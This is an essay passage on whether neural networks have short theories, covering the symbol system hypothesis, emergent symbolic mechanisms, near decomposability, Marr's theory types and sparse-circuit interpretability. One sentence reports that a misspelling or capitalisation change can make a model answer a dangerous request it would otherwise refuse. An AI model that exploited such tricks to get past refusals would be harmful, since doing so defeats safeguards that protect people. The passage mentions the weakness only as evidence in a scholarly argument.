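It is hard to say what would count against the general statement. In one of Newell and Simon's own examples, a competent solver of the equation ax + b = cx + d subtracts cx and b from both sides, divides by a − c and never takes a wrong turn. They count this as search in a tree with only one branch at each step. In another example, 31 dominoes must cover a chessboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corners. Trying every arrangement would take far too long, but a solver can see that the task is impossible because the missing corners have the same colour and each domino covers one square of each colour. Newell and Simon suggest that someone who sees this may still be searching, but through possible ways to represent the problem. If both routine calculation and sudden insight are search, it is hard to think of a method that isn't. Evidence could contradict only their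 claims about amounts, such as how many branches a good chess player examines.

### Systems without explicit symbols

By 2007 the main objections to the physical symbol system hypothesis were still arguments about what intelligence requires. Nilsson, the logicist of the previous section, reviewed them in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* (2007). Some critics held that symbols inside a machine mean nothing until the senses connect them to the world, or that intelligent behaviour also needs non-symbolic processing. These objections mainly challenge sufficiency. Others held that brains do not compute, or that they are "mindless", which mainly challenges necessity. Nilsson wrote of a "presumed" need for grounding and of "supposed" facts about brains, so the critics do not seem to have persuaded him. Neither side had an experiment that the other would have accepted as decisive.

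The success of neural networks changed the debate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts them with SOAR, a program that models human thought by explicitly storing and manipulating symbols. Language models hold their information as vectors (lists of numbers), yet even GPT-3, an early model, could solve school mathematics problems. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) likewise describes intelligence as better modelled by networks than by a discrete symbol system, but adds that language models still reasoned less well than people.

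*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make an argument about human minds, where Newell and Simon had looked for evidence that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", and that symbol systems guarantee this ability but neural networks do not. Modern networks manage such recombination fairly well. About 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. But networks also fail in unsystematic ways. For example, a misspelling or a change of capitals can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. They also need trillions of words of text, while a person learns from perhaps 10 to 100 million. The paper concludes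 that people's ability to combine ideas is no longer good evidence that their minds are symbolic. That seems right, but it only removes an argument that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence, and does not provide a counterexample.

A neural network would refute the necessity claim if it were generally intelligent and not a physical symbol system. A defender can deny that any network has the full range of human intelligence, but this defence gets weaker as the models improve. The more interesting defences hold that the networks are physical symbol systems.

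### The defence from hardware

Neural networks run on digital computers, which are physical symbol systems. A network's parameters are numbers in memory that a program manipulates. Every intelligent network so far has therefore run on a physical symbol system, so these networks do not refute the claim that intelligence requires one.

This defence keeps the wording of the claim but removes its content. A weather forecast also runs on a digital computer, and nobody learns anything about storms from that. Suppose an engineer built a circuit that used continuous voltages in place of the parameters and answered every question just as the digital version does. Under this defence, the digital version would support the hypothesis and the circuit would refute it, although both reach their answers in the same way.

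Newell and Simon had ruled the defence out themselves. They wrote that their hypothesis goes far beyond the familiar point that a universal machine can carry out any computation that somebody can specify, because it makes a "specific architectural assertion" about intelligent systems. The defence gives up that assertion. (The same reasoning does help the sufficiency claim. If a network on an ordinary computer ever reaches general intelligence, then somebody will have organised a physical symbol system to show it, though in a way that neither author had in mind.)

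### Symbols that training produces

The other defence is that networks learn to process symbols even though nobody builds symbols into them. Unlike the defence from hardware, this one could turn out to be wrong.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the hypothesis on Llama3-70B, a model whose parameters are public. They gave the model two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. For example, the correct continuation of "moon ladder moon, grape river grape, clock sand" is "clock". This prompt follows the pattern ABA, while others followed ABB. They drew the words at random, so associations between particular words could not help, but the model still got 95 per cent right.

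Yang and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible, and found three kinds that work in sequence. Some heads in the early layers mark each word with its role, A or B, according to which words match. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads look up the word that currently has that role and produce it. To check this, they ran the model on pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles, as the last "moon" does in "moon ladder moon" and "ladder moon moon". They copied a head's output from one run into the other and measured how far the answer moved towards what the other role would require. When they removed the heads with the largest effects first, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero, but when they started with the least important heads, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

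This is close to Newell and Simon's definition. A role that gives the model access to a word designates that word, much as an address designates the contents of a memory location. The model may even do something like interpretation, because the heads that predict the next role are largely the same heads that produce "function vectors", internal vectors that represent the task illustrated by the examples (the two scores have a correlation of 0.82). But the roles are not pure symbols, because the outputs of these heads also contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the model as performing an approximate version of symbol processing. Their evidence comes from one model and one simple task, and it does not address the conditions about stable expressions and unlimited storage.

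McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approached the question from the other side, by writing down what a symbolic vector would look like and checking whether networks contain it. Their equation is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where each fᵢ is a vector for an element, such as a letter, and each rᵢ is a vector for its position. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b stretch and shift the result. In the simplest case, the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3). Adding the letters without positions would give 4 for both.

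McCoy and colleagues trained networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They fitted the equation to each network's internal vectors, then replaced those vectors with the equation's output. With positions counted from both ends of the list, the networks still produced the whole list correctly at least 97.3 per cent of the time, on average, for every combination of design and task. A version of the equation that recorded the letters without their positions did badly. The equation could have failed, because it requires strict relations between vectors. If positions run from left to right, for instance, the vector for QMZ, minus the one for QS, plus the one for VS, must equal the one for VMZ.

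The equation also fitted the vectors of seven language models. By editing one model's vectors, McCoy and colleagues could make it treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as if the lawyer were the clever one. For sentences of varying form, though, a structure based on word order fitted better than the one a linguist would have drawn, based on grammatical role. They also trained separate networks to reconstruct such sentences from the language models' vectors, and these networks were more accurate when given the equation's output instead. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the models realise the structure imperfectly. They compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow. A physical symbol system needs processes as well as structures, so even a perfect fit would establish only the structural half of the definition.

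The best evidence against this defence comes from Li and Webb's *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They then replaced a network's average internal signal for one role with the signal for the other and measured the flip rate, which is how often the network gave the answer that the opposite rule requires. A high flip rate means that the network depends on something like a symbol for the role. When any word could take either role in training, the flip rate was 98 per cent. When each word had only one role, the flip rate fell to nearly zero, but the networks still got almost everything right on new examples of the same kind. So a network can do this task very well without the symbolic mechanism.

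But that success can be fragile. Li and Webb also tested networks on prompts that reversed the roles words had in training. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words and strictly fixed roles failed, while those with larger vocabularies passed. In general, variety in the training data had a large effect. With 100 words, the flip rate was 5 per cent for two rules and 95 per cent for ten. Some of the networks with small vocabularies did develop the mechanism after much more training.

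The type of network mattered much less. A plain network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs. This is awkward for Newell and Simon, whose claim was about architecture, because the symbols here seem to come from the data. However, Li and Webb reproduced only part of what Llama3-70B does. Their networks learned to mark roles but applied the rule by a different method.

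This evidence supports a narrower claim than Newell and Simon's, namely that networks that must handle unfamiliar combinations tend to develop approximate symbols. Even this may partly reflect the choice of tasks. Patterns like ABA, arithmetic and computer code are already symbolic, so finding symbols there may not show that networks develop them for other tasks. Looking for symbols in a network that recognises faces or controls a robot's balance would be more informative. Griffiths and colleagues similarly suggest keeping symbols as a description of the problems that minds and networks have to solve, while leaving open how they solve them.

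### Exceptions to germ theory and to the hypothesis

The hypothesis guided a great deal of research without passing or failing a decisive test. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell called the notion of a physical symbol system the most fundamental contribution AI and computer science had made to cognitive science. Many researchers later moved to neural networks because the networks performed better, and the people who now look for symbols inside them are working on a revised version of the hypothesis.

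The vagueness of qualitative laws does not by itself explain this, because germ theory is also qualitative and it fared better. Germ theory, which Newell and Simon praised despite its exceptions, claims only that most diseases come from germs, so scurvy does not refute it. Their own necessity claim covers any system with general intelligence, so a single exception would refute it. Its defenders therefore had a strong incentive to stretch the definition of a symbol system whenever an exception threatened.

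Germ theory also had a method of detection. Robert Koch and others could take an organism from a sick animal, grow it, give it to a healthy animal and see whether the disease followed. They could also look for the organism and not find it. For decades nobody had a comparable method for symbols in a brain or a network. Copying an attention head's output from one run to another, or removing the head, is a rough equivalent. This became possible only because researchers can record and change everything inside a network.

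The fault seems to lie mostly with this particular law, but its form is partly to blame. A short general statement can mention something without specifying how to detect it, whereas an equation at least has to name quantities that somebody could measure. If Newell and Simon had written that most intelligent systems contain symbols, and that researchers should look for them, they would have claimed less but still given someone enough reason to look inside Llama3-70B.

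## When a complex system has a short description

A useful theory has to leave out most of the details of its subject, so the 70 billion parameters of Llama3-70B are not a useful theory of the model, even though they describe it completely. The gas law leaves out the individual molecules, and germ theory leaves out nearly everything about the patient. Both work because the missing details hardly affect the answer. If every detail of a system mattered, no short equation or qualitative law could describe it, and both Herbert Simon and the theorists of learning mechanics would be wrong about it.

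Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a reason to expect that people can safely ignore most of the detail in most complex systems. He argued that these systems usually consist of parts within parts, which interact strongly within their groups and only weakly between them, and he called such systems nearly decomposable. The claim is about as general as the physical symbol system hypothesis, but researchers can measure how strong the interactions between groups are compared with those inside them.

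### Two rooms and four cubicles

Simon's example was a well-insulated building. Its rooms have good but imperfect walls, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. If the two cubicles in a room differ by one degree, the flow of heat through the partition changes the temperature of each by 1 degree per hour. The wall between the rooms separates A1 from B1 and A2 from B2, and there the rate is only 0.01. The rates of exchange are then:

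| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large entries sit in two blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. One can write any nearly decomposable table, or matrix, in the same way:

R = S + εW

S contains the strong interactions within groups, W contains the interactions between groups, and ε is a small number, here 0.01. The temperature of cubicle A1 changes according to

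dA1/dt = (A2 − A1) + 0.01(B1 − A1)

and the other three cubicles follow the same pattern. Adding the equations for A1 and A2 makes the strong terms cancel, because any heat that A1 loses to A2 stays in the room. The average temperature of room A therefore depends only on the average temperature of room B, and the difference between the two averages shrinks at a rate of 0.02. Subtracting the equations gives the difference between cubicles in the same room, which shrinks a hundred times faster, at a rate between 2 and 2.02.

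Suppose the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in room A and at 12 and 8 degrees in room B. After three hours, the two cubicles in room A differ by about 0.02 degrees, while the rooms' average temperatures still differ by 14.1 degrees, down from 15. After a hundred hours, the rooms differ by 2 degrees. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe everything that happens next. This saves only two thermometers here, but in a building with a hundred rooms of fifty cubicles each, it would save 4,900.

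*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) gives the general result that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with a simpler system that has one variable for each of them. In the short run each subsystem changes almost independently, and in the long run only the subsystems' totals or averages matter. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) treats the version for probabilities. If a mouse wanders among the cubicles of a room and seldom gets through the wall to another room, after a short while its chance of being in a particular cubicle of its room no longer depends on which cubicle of that room it started in.

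The four cubicles are an unusually easy case because their symmetry makes the equation for the averages exact. If only A1 and B1 shared a wall, the flow between the rooms would depend on the temperatures of those two cubicles, and the averages would give a slightly wrong answer. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) analyses how the accuracy of such averages depends on ε and on the properties of the groups. If ε were 1, the difference between the rooms would shrink at a rate of 2, no more slowly than the differences inside them, so there would be no later period in which one thermometer per room was enough.

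Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, though he conceded that they are "vanishingly few" among all the systems one can imagine. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule together, for example, have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while the hydrogen bonds between molecules have about 10, so chemists can treat molecules as units. In his economic example, the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices, but Simon had to make an exception for household consumption, which has strong links with almost every industry.

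Near decomposability combines the two kinds of statement that Simon contrasted in 1993. The generalisation that many natural systems are nearly decomposable is a law of qualitative structure, and a theorem gives the consequences for their behaviour. The theorem is useful only where the law holds, and researchers have to establish that by measurement.

### The two watchmakers

Simon used a parable to explain why such systems should be common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

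Suppose the chance of an interruption is p = 0.01 for each part added. The average number of parts a watchmaker must pick up before he gets n in a row without an interruption is

N(n) = [1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1]/p

Tempus needs to add 1,000 parts in a row without interruption, which takes about 2.3 million parts on average. Hora needs only ten in a row, which takes 10.6 on average, and he completes 111 such assemblies for each watch, or about 1,170 parts. So Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon's own estimate was 4,000, because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, but nine in ten of those attempts succeed and use ten. Simon did not want anyone to take the number seriously, because the assumptions are unrealistic. He concluded that complex things arise much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, so the complex things we find in nature will mostly be hierarchies.

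The argument explains why hierarchies are common, but it does not show that every complex system is one. Simon wrote that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchic, people may largely fail to notice or understand them, so the world could look more hierarchic than it is. He thought evolution's tendency to produce hierarchies was "at least half the truth" and left the rest open. His definition of hierarchy is also broad. It counts a diamond and a volume of gas as very flat hierarchies, and a nylon chain as a limiting case. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of the essay, recalled that the notion of hierarchy "came under pressure" when researchers began to apply complexity theory to organisations and other social systems.

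It is doubtful whether the parable applies to neural networks. A training program adjusts all the parameters together, thousands of times, rather than assembling a network from finished pieces, and an interruption loses almost no work if the program has saved its progress. In another of Simon's examples, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each takes about fifty billion billion attempts to open by trial and error, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at the right setting. The slope of the loss gives similar feedback on every parameter at every step, except that the right setting for one parameter depends on all the others. Training can therefore make progress without stable subassemblies. The argument from evolution gives no reason to expect them in a trained network, so researchers have to examine the network to find out whether it has any.

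### Systems that are their own simplest description

Simon allowed that a structure might have no redundancy, so that nobody could infer any part of it from the rest. People could describe such a structure only by presenting all of it. David Marr, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied vision, thought much of AI might be like this.

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977), Marr distinguished two types of theory. A Type 1 theory states what a system computes and why, separately from how it does so. For example, the theory of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is the same whichever algorithm is used. Marr held that such a theory is a permanent result, much like one in mathematics. A Type 2 theory applies when many processes solve a problem by acting at once, and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

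Marr's candidate for Type 2 was protein folding. A protein is a long chain that settles into a particular shape as it moves about in water. At any moment only a few of the possible interactions between its parts are decisive, and these change over time. A simplified theory has to leave some interactions out, but each of them may be crucial at some stage, which would not happen in a nearly decomposable system. In Marr's day the most promising approach was to simulate the whole process in detail. Much later, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as experiments do, using a large neural network trained on known structures. Marr expected that the only virtue of a Type 2 solution might be that it works, and AlphaFold 2 is close to that description.

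Marr argued that nobody can be sure a problem has no Type 1 theory, because researchers may just have failed to find it. In a large program, the one decision that matters can be hard to see among hundreds of small administrative ones, and the program's author may conclude that the problem is inherently messy. But people can also go wrong by insisting on a tidy theory. Bela Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in certain simple statistics of their brightness. The rule was elegant and fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same. Marr preferred an explanation based on a set of rather untidy processes that group the marks in an image. He warned that even when a concise theory usually predicts correctly, the true explanation might be quite different in nature.

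Marr's distinction is separate from the one between formal and qualitative theories. A program that solves a problem by brute force is formal in Simon's sense, but it is a Type 2 theory and too long to help anyone understand the problem. The germ theory of disease is short and contains no mathematics. Anyone who asks whether a theory of neural networks will be formal or qualitative is assuming that a short one exists. Marr also thought there was a spectrum between his two types, and he expected a single system to need both. Even his own theory of how people recognise shapes, which he considered relatively clean, depended on steps that seemed likely to remain messy.

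In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram made a more general claim about systems that resist short descriptions. He called a computation irreducible if no way of finding its outcome is much quicker than carrying out every step. His examples were cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all update at once according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, one can prove without running the program that after 1,024 steps there will be just two black cells, 1,024 places to the left and right of the first. Under Rule 30, a cell becomes black if either its left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) is black, but not both. From the same start, this produces a pattern that looks random. Nobody knows a quick way to work out the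 colour of the middle cell after a million steps, but nobody has proved that there is none, so Marr's difficulty arises in mathematics too.

Whether a complex system has a short description depends on what someone wants to know about it. Irreducibility concerns exact predictions, so it is a less serious obstacle to a theory than it may seem. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some cellular automata with apparently irreducible behaviour follow simple rules once one groups the cells into blocks and ignores some of the detail. Training a network may well be irreducible, in that nobody can find the final parameters without doing the training, but scaling laws still predict the final loss.

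### The recipe instead of the parameters

Simon distinguished between describing what something is like, as a blueprint does, and describing how to make it, as a recipe does. For example, we can define a circle as the set of points at an equal distance from a given point, or explain how to draw it with a compass. Sometimes the recipe is much shorter. The list 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on is endless, but the instruction to start at 1 and keep adding 2 fits on one line.

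Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, apply this idea to networks without using Simon's terms. They point out that everyone in the field understands the short code that defines and trains a network, but nobody they know feels they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, for now, people understand a network best through its architecture, its objective (the loss) and its learning rule.

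Lillicrap and Kording argue that only some skills can be compressed into a few rules. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. No such short set of rules is known for Go. People have written instructional books about Go for centuries, and a player who had learned any handful of rules would still improve a good deal by learning others. Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to compress networks that classify everyday photographs. In 2019 researchers could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters, and even those small versions were unreadable.

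Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a trained network has no short description because the world it learns about is full of facts that no principle implies. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that one of them is red in a famous song. A network that recognises many kinds of object must store a great many such facts, so most of the information in its parameters comes from its training data and cannot be shortened much. For this reason Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison between a brain and a gas. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and retain little trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of events going back to the animal's birth.

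The recipe is useful in practice because someone who has it can change the data or the objective and get a network for a different task, whereas the parameters alone only let them use the network for the task it already performs. Li and Webb gave a good example of this kind of explanation in their experiments with patterns such as ABA, described in the previous section, when they explained the presence or absence of a symbolic mechanism by the variety of the training data.

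But the recipe is short only if one leaves out the training data, which for a large language model means trillions of words. The recipe is also little help when a particular network makes a mistake. Faumi's damaged GPT-2 tended to choose the wrong name in a simple sentence, and Faumi needed to look at the attention heads because the training rule does not explain why.

Another weakness is that Lillicrap and Kording set a very high standard by asking for a description from which a programmer could write the network by hand. Physicians understand a lot about the heart without being able to build one. A partial account of a network might likewise explain one of its abilities, or predict one of its failures, while leaving out most of what it has learned. Lillicrap and Kording grant that incomplete models can be useful, for example in predicting eye movements, but they doubt that such a model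 could perform a complicated task. They may well be right, but a theory does not have to perform the task it explains.

### The ant on the beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon described another way complicated behaviour can have a simple explanation. An ant walking home across a beach climbs dunes at an angle and goes round pebbles, leaving an irregular path that is hard to describe. But the ant has only a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it meets it, so the complexity of the path comes from the beach. Another small creature with the same destination might take much the same route, even if its insides were completely different.

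Simon proposed that people are like this too, at least when they think. His evidence included puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters. If the solver assigns the letters one at a time and abandons a line as soon as it leads to a contradiction, only 68 branches need checking. A better solver starts with the most informative column. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9. D + D is 10, so T is 0 and E must be 9. Continuing this way leaves almost nothing to try. Simon observed that once a person has chosen a strategy, the course of the search depends only on the puzzle. A psychologist who watches the solver learns a lot about arithmetic, something about the solver's strategy and memory limits, and almost nothing about nerve cells.

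Simon qualified this hypothesis heavily by proposing to count most of the information in people's heads as part of their environment. This makes the hypothesis much easier to defend, since anything complicated that a person has learned no longer counts against the simplicity of the person. To a psychologist this looks a little suspicious, because it is hard to separate a person's memory from the thinker.

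Simon's argument that an ant's complex path reflects its complex surroundings applies more naturally to a neural network. The learning rule and the architecture are short, the same ones serve for many tasks, and trained networks differ largely because of their data. If Simon's argument is right, a theory of trained networks needs a theory of data. For example, a network trained to predict the tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time cannot achieve an average loss below 0.88 bits on new tosses, however large the network is, because the coin is that unpredictable. Anyone can calculate this limit from the coin's bias alone. English text must set a similar limit, but no one can calculate it, because no one has a formula for English.

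Advocates of learning mechanics accept that this is a problem. The architecture, the loss and the learning rule are easy to write down, but Simon and colleagues say that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though researchers can inspect every training example. One response would be to build a theory around a few summary statistics of the data, as a physicist might describe a rough surface by its average slope. This could work for predicting the loss, but it would not help with the facts about balloons, because they are not statistics.

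The argument from environment also has a limit that Simon himself pointed out. Behaviour reflects the environment only as far as the system has adapted to it, and where adaptation fails, behaviour also reflects the system's internal structure. The differences between Li and Webb's networks, for example, affected their answers only when the prompts reversed the roles that words had played in training. Knowing the environment is therefore not enough for people who worry about how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

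### Tests on trained networks

Whether a trained network is nearly decomposable is an empirical question, but Simon's theorem does not apply directly to networks. It concerns systems like the four cubicles, in which quantities change over time and affect one another at fixed rates. In a network, the effect of one unit on another depends on the input, and the signal passes through the layers once instead of settling slowly. Researchers have therefore looked for looser versions of near decomposability.

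Researchers first studied the wiring. In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues treated each network as a graph, with neurons as points and parameter sizes as the strengths of the links between them. They divided the neurons into groups and calculated the strength of the links leaving each group as a fraction of the strength of all the links attached to its members. The sum of these fractions is called the normalised cut. For the four cubicles, it is about 0.02 if the groups are the rooms and 1.98 if each group takes one cubicle from each room. Trained networks were usually easier to divide than untrained ones, and often easier than networks with the same parameters shuffled.

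This was evidence of some organisation, but a network can be easier to divide than a shuffled one and still be far from an ε of 0.01. Wiring is also an uncertain guide to function. In 2020 Róbert Csordás and colleagues looked for the parameters a network needs for each part of a task, and found that networks often used different parameters for the same operation in different contexts, where a programmer would have reused one subroutine. Modern language models raise a further difficulty, because all their layers read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which is linked to almost everything, like household consumption in Simon's economy.

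Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained networks to have few connections. They trained small language models, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest parameters in each part of the model to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand parameters were nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

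They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do it to a given accuracy while every other unit was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the model alone, performance on the task fell severely.

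The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. A reader can follow the whole mechanism, which is rare in a language model.

In another circuit, the model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checking whether the result exceeds a threshold. Each bracket's contribution to the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n when there are n tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistakenly close very long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, although nobody had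 traced the mechanism in those. The circuit description is a qualitative account of what is connected to what, but it led to a quantitative prediction that could easily have been wrong.

These models are not nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. The circuits are separable for a particular task, when the remaining connections don't matter, but the same units may do other work on other inputs. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they examined by hand because the circuits seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. In the more complicated circuits, concepts were still spread over several units.

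Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser at a fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and they do not expect models of this kind to match the best dense ones. Some of the extra computation is due to problems such as neurons that stop working during training and chips that handle sparse calculations badly, so it is not a reliable measure of how much a network gains from dense connections.

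Ordinary models may not contain circuits like those found in specially trained ones. Gao and colleagues began to test this by training a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. Altering a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model contains something corresponding to the sparse circuit, at least for quotation marks, but they cover only two signals in a four-layer model.

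*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single parameters in one of the sparse models trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the non-zero parameters in the sparse models had explanations of their own, far more than in the dense ones. The study also counts zeros as trivially interpretable. In a model where 999 parameters in 1,000 are zero, that alone would make nearly all of them interpretable, so the figure for the non-zero parameters is more informative.

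Dense networks may still decompose in a way that their wiring conceals. Many researchers suspect superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many of them. In that case the units would be the wrong parts to look for. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better ones without retraining the network. It writes the full list of parameters as a sum:

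θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

Each component is a list of numbers as long as the original, and the aim is for each input to need only a few components. For example, in a network with two parameters, (3, 1) could be the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1). One component might handle quotation marks and the other brackets, but inspecting the wiring would not separate them because each involves both parameters.

The first versions of the method, from 2025, dealt mainly with toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends it to language models trained on natural data. The test is to remove the components that an input supposedly does not need and see whether the output changes. Stochastic parameter decomposition, the second of the 2025 versions, removed components at random, so it could miss a combination whose removal changes the output. The 2026 version searches for the removals that change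 the output most, and it also favours components that few inputs need. The components add up to the original parameters and the network loses no ability, which is an advantage over sparse training.

However, a network could pass this test and still have no short description. It might separate cleanly into a hundred thousand components, each active on a few inputs and each needing its own explanation, and the full description would then be more like an encyclopedia than a theory. Simon's building was easy to describe because it had few rooms and each needed only one number. Gao and colleagues expect their own circuits to become very large for complicated behaviour, and they allow that capable language models may perform some tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

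## Explanation in molecular biology

A living cell is also too complicated to describe in full, yet biologists can explain in a page how it makes a protein. Molecular biology, which studies life through molecules such as DNA, was Herbert Simon's first example of a science whose theory consists mostly of laws of qualitative structure. The cell doctrine, an example he used with Newell, is about a century older than the field, so it reveals little about how molecular biologists work. Protein synthesis is a better test. Biologists worked out most of the process between 1953 and 1966, using two general claims for which they had almost no evidence. For a few years, a mathematical theory that turned out to be false also tempted them.

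### How a cell makes a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, drawn from twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that lets it do a particular job, such as speeding up one chemical reaction. The same kind of bond joins each amino acid to the next, so the difficulty for the cell is getting them into the right order. The order comes from DNA, which has two strands made of four kinds of unit called bases (A, C, G and T). A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so either strand determines the other.

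In a bacterium the process runs roughly like this:

1. An enzyme binds to the DNA near the start of a gene, separates the strands and assembles a matching chain of RNA along one of them. RNA resembles DNA but has U in place of T. This copy is the messenger RNA.
2. Other enzymes attach amino acids to small molecules called transfer RNAs. Each of these enzymes handles one kind of amino acid.
3. A ribosome, which is a large particle of RNA and protein, binds to the messenger. A transfer RNA pairs with the starting codon, usually AUG. (A codon is a group of three bases.)
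4. A transfer RNA that matches the next codon pairs with it. The ribosome joins the new amino acid to the chain and moves along by three bases. This step repeats for each codon.
5. At UAA, UAG or UGA, a protein binds in place of a transfer RNA and releases the finished chain.

The messenger AUG UUU GGC UAA, for example, gives methionine, phenylalanine and glycine, and then the chain ends.

This account explains why a tiny change in a gene can cause serious disease. In the 1950s Vernon Ingram found that the haemoglobin of people with sickle-cell anaemia has valine at one position where other people's has glutamic acid. A change of one base is enough to cause this difference. The explanation describes the parts, what each one does and in what order, without using equations. Biologists can use it to predict what will happen if a part is missing or altered.

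### Crick's two principles

Francis Crick, who had discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, lectured on protein synthesis in September 1957, when much of this was unknown. As Cobb (2017) recounts in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, nobody had identified messenger RNA, and some biologists still doubted that DNA and RNA had anything to do with making proteins. In the published version of 1958, Crick, in *On Protein Synthesis*, put forward two principles:

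- The sequence hypothesis: what is specific about a piece of DNA or RNA lies only in the order of its bases, and this order is a simple code for the order of amino acids in a particular protein.
- The central dogma: once information has passed into protein, it cannot get out again. "Information" here means the exact order of the bases or amino acids.

Crick admitted that the direct evidence for both was "negligible". He recommended them because people who tried to build a theory without them generally ended "in the wilderness".

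Before he could state either principle, Crick had to decide what to leave out. Textbooks listed more than twenty amino acids, but he treated the extra ones as standard ones that the cell had modified later. A protein's activity depends on its folded shape, but he assumed that the chain folds by itself, which reduced a three-dimensional problem to one about a line of symbols. This assumption began as what the review *Crick's sequence hypothesis* calls "pure expediency", but in 1961 Christian Anfinsen showed that one enzyme, ribonuclease, does refold by itself in a test tube, though many proteins need help from others. The case fits well with Newell and Simon's claim that qualitative laws set the terms for later research.

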